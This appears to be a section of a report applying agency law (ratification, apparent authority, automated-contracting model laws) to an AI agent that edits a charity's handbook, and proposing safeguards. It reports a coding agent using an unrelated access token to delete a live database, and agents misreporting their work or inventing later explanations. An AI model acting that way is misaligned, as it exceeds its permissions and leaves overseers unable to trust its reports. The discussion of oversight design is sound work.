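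Ratification is a principal's later acceptance of an agent's unauthorised act. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that the act then binds the principal as if the agent had been authorised from the start. The principal must know all the material facts and specify the act being accepted, so open-ended consent is ineffective. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction *4.7 Ratification* (2025) requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events.

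DeMott illustrates the requirement with *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case. A lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the fund's money, but the court held that ratification was not clear without more facts.

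By these standards, a manager who approves 1,000 edits without reading them does not ratify any of the five mistakes. This changes if the finance officer discovers that "full-time" is missing and keeps paying, because silence can amount to ratification when the principal knows the facts and has reason to know that the other side will take silence as acceptance.

A principal generally can't accept only the convenient parts of a transaction, a rule that Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* also records for California. DeMott explains that the other party would otherwise end up with a deal it never made. Most handbook edits are independent, so the charity can fairly keep 995 and reject five. But suppose the agent had extended the training money to part-time staff and, in the same rule, reduced it from £500 to £400. Keeping the reduction while cancelling the extension would be unfair.

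Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent with apparent authority can affect the principal's legal position even if the principal didn't know about the particular act. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the principal's own words or conduct led to that belief. A part-time employee who reads the handbook on the charity's website and then pays for a course is in a position comparable to the third party's, because the charity published the handbook as its own.

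If nobody notices the mistake for five years, the charity has not ratified it, but people who relied on the handbook still have a good argument for keeping their money. Apparent authority ends when an outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent has authority. By analogy, a clear notice to staff would stop new claims without disturbing old ones. If the mistake is caught after one day, normally nobody has accepted the new wording or relied on it, and the charity can restore the old words.

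DeMott also warns that a principal who can ratify whenever it likes has a valuable option, since it can wait to see whether the unauthorised act turns out well while the other party remains uncertain. In Germany the other party can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence then count as a refusal, but Belgium sets no time limit for ratification.

Recent proposals for automated contracts settle such questions in advance. The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2025) from UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system, even if the outcome was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An optional article protects a user who could not reasonably have expected the action, but only if the other party knew or should have known this.

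*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft, offers businesses several clauses to choose from. Under one, a party is bound by a system's unexpected action unless the party gives prompt notice. A similar clause would give the charity a reason to look for mistakes early. But the draft doesn't specify whether the time for notice runs from the action or from its discovery, which determines whether notice of a mistake found after five years could still count as prompt.

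### Keeping the original and planning a reversal

The charity needs the old handbook to apply any of this, since without it nobody can show that the training money was once for full-time staff only. It should keep a copy where the agent can't reach it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment hit a credentials problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. The company had stored its backups close by.

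A copy of the old handbook also becomes less useful for undoing mistakes as time passes. The charity can restore the whole copy after one day, but after five years that would wipe out the many amendments made to the new handbook. It then has to reverse a single edit instead, which is much easier if the log kept the edits separate. Restoring the words won't recover money or undo a refusal of leave, so the charity should also decide in advance who may order a reversal and who will contact the people affected.

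The original handbook is also useful for the next revision. When Laban and colleagues extended their test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score kept falling, to below 60 percent. An agent that restates the handbook every year from its own previous version could similarly accumulate mistakes. Comparing each new version with the original and the charity's own amendments would expose them.

### Where agents differ from revisers

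An agent works much faster than a reviser and can repeat one mistake in many places. Texas has been revising its statutes since 1963, while an agent could restate the handbooks of a hundred charities in a day. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's view that agency law stops being useful just where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble.

A reviser's draft has no force until the legislature enacts it, but an agent with access to the live payroll system can change someone's pay as soon as it edits a setting, before anyone can object.

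When revisers make a mistake in a statute, courts eventually decide what the new words mean, and their decisions guide later cases. A charity has no such court to interpret its internal rules. Courts and tribunals do sometimes decide who is responsible for an automated system and must bear the loss, but such a ruling doesn't help a manager interpret a phrase like "ten years' service". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes how an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and a Canadian tribunal rejected that defence.

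An agent may also misreport its work. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research finding that some failures in real coding sessions arose from what the agent reported. Human revisers leave things out of their notes too, but their colleagues can question them and usually get an answer from memory. An agent asked about an edit months later may have only the text in front of it, and may produce a new explanation.

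Good design can close some of these gaps. If the agent can edit only copies, as with the access rules, an administrator's decision to publish them is a form of enactment. Publishing 50 edits at a time would slow the agent down and limit the harm from any one mistake. The mandate can name a person to settle disputed wording and require them to publish their decisions. Misreporting is easier to detect if separate software records what the agent does. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a verifiable chain of authority behind each agent, which would let outsiders check what the agent is authorized to do and rely less on appearances.

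These measures work well for enactment and for the record, since software can enforce both. They work less well for speed, because an agent that waits for people to read every edit loses much of its advantage over a human reviser. An arbiter appointed by the charity is also a weaker protection than a court, and an employee who has wrongly lost five years of training money may reasonably want an outsider to decide.
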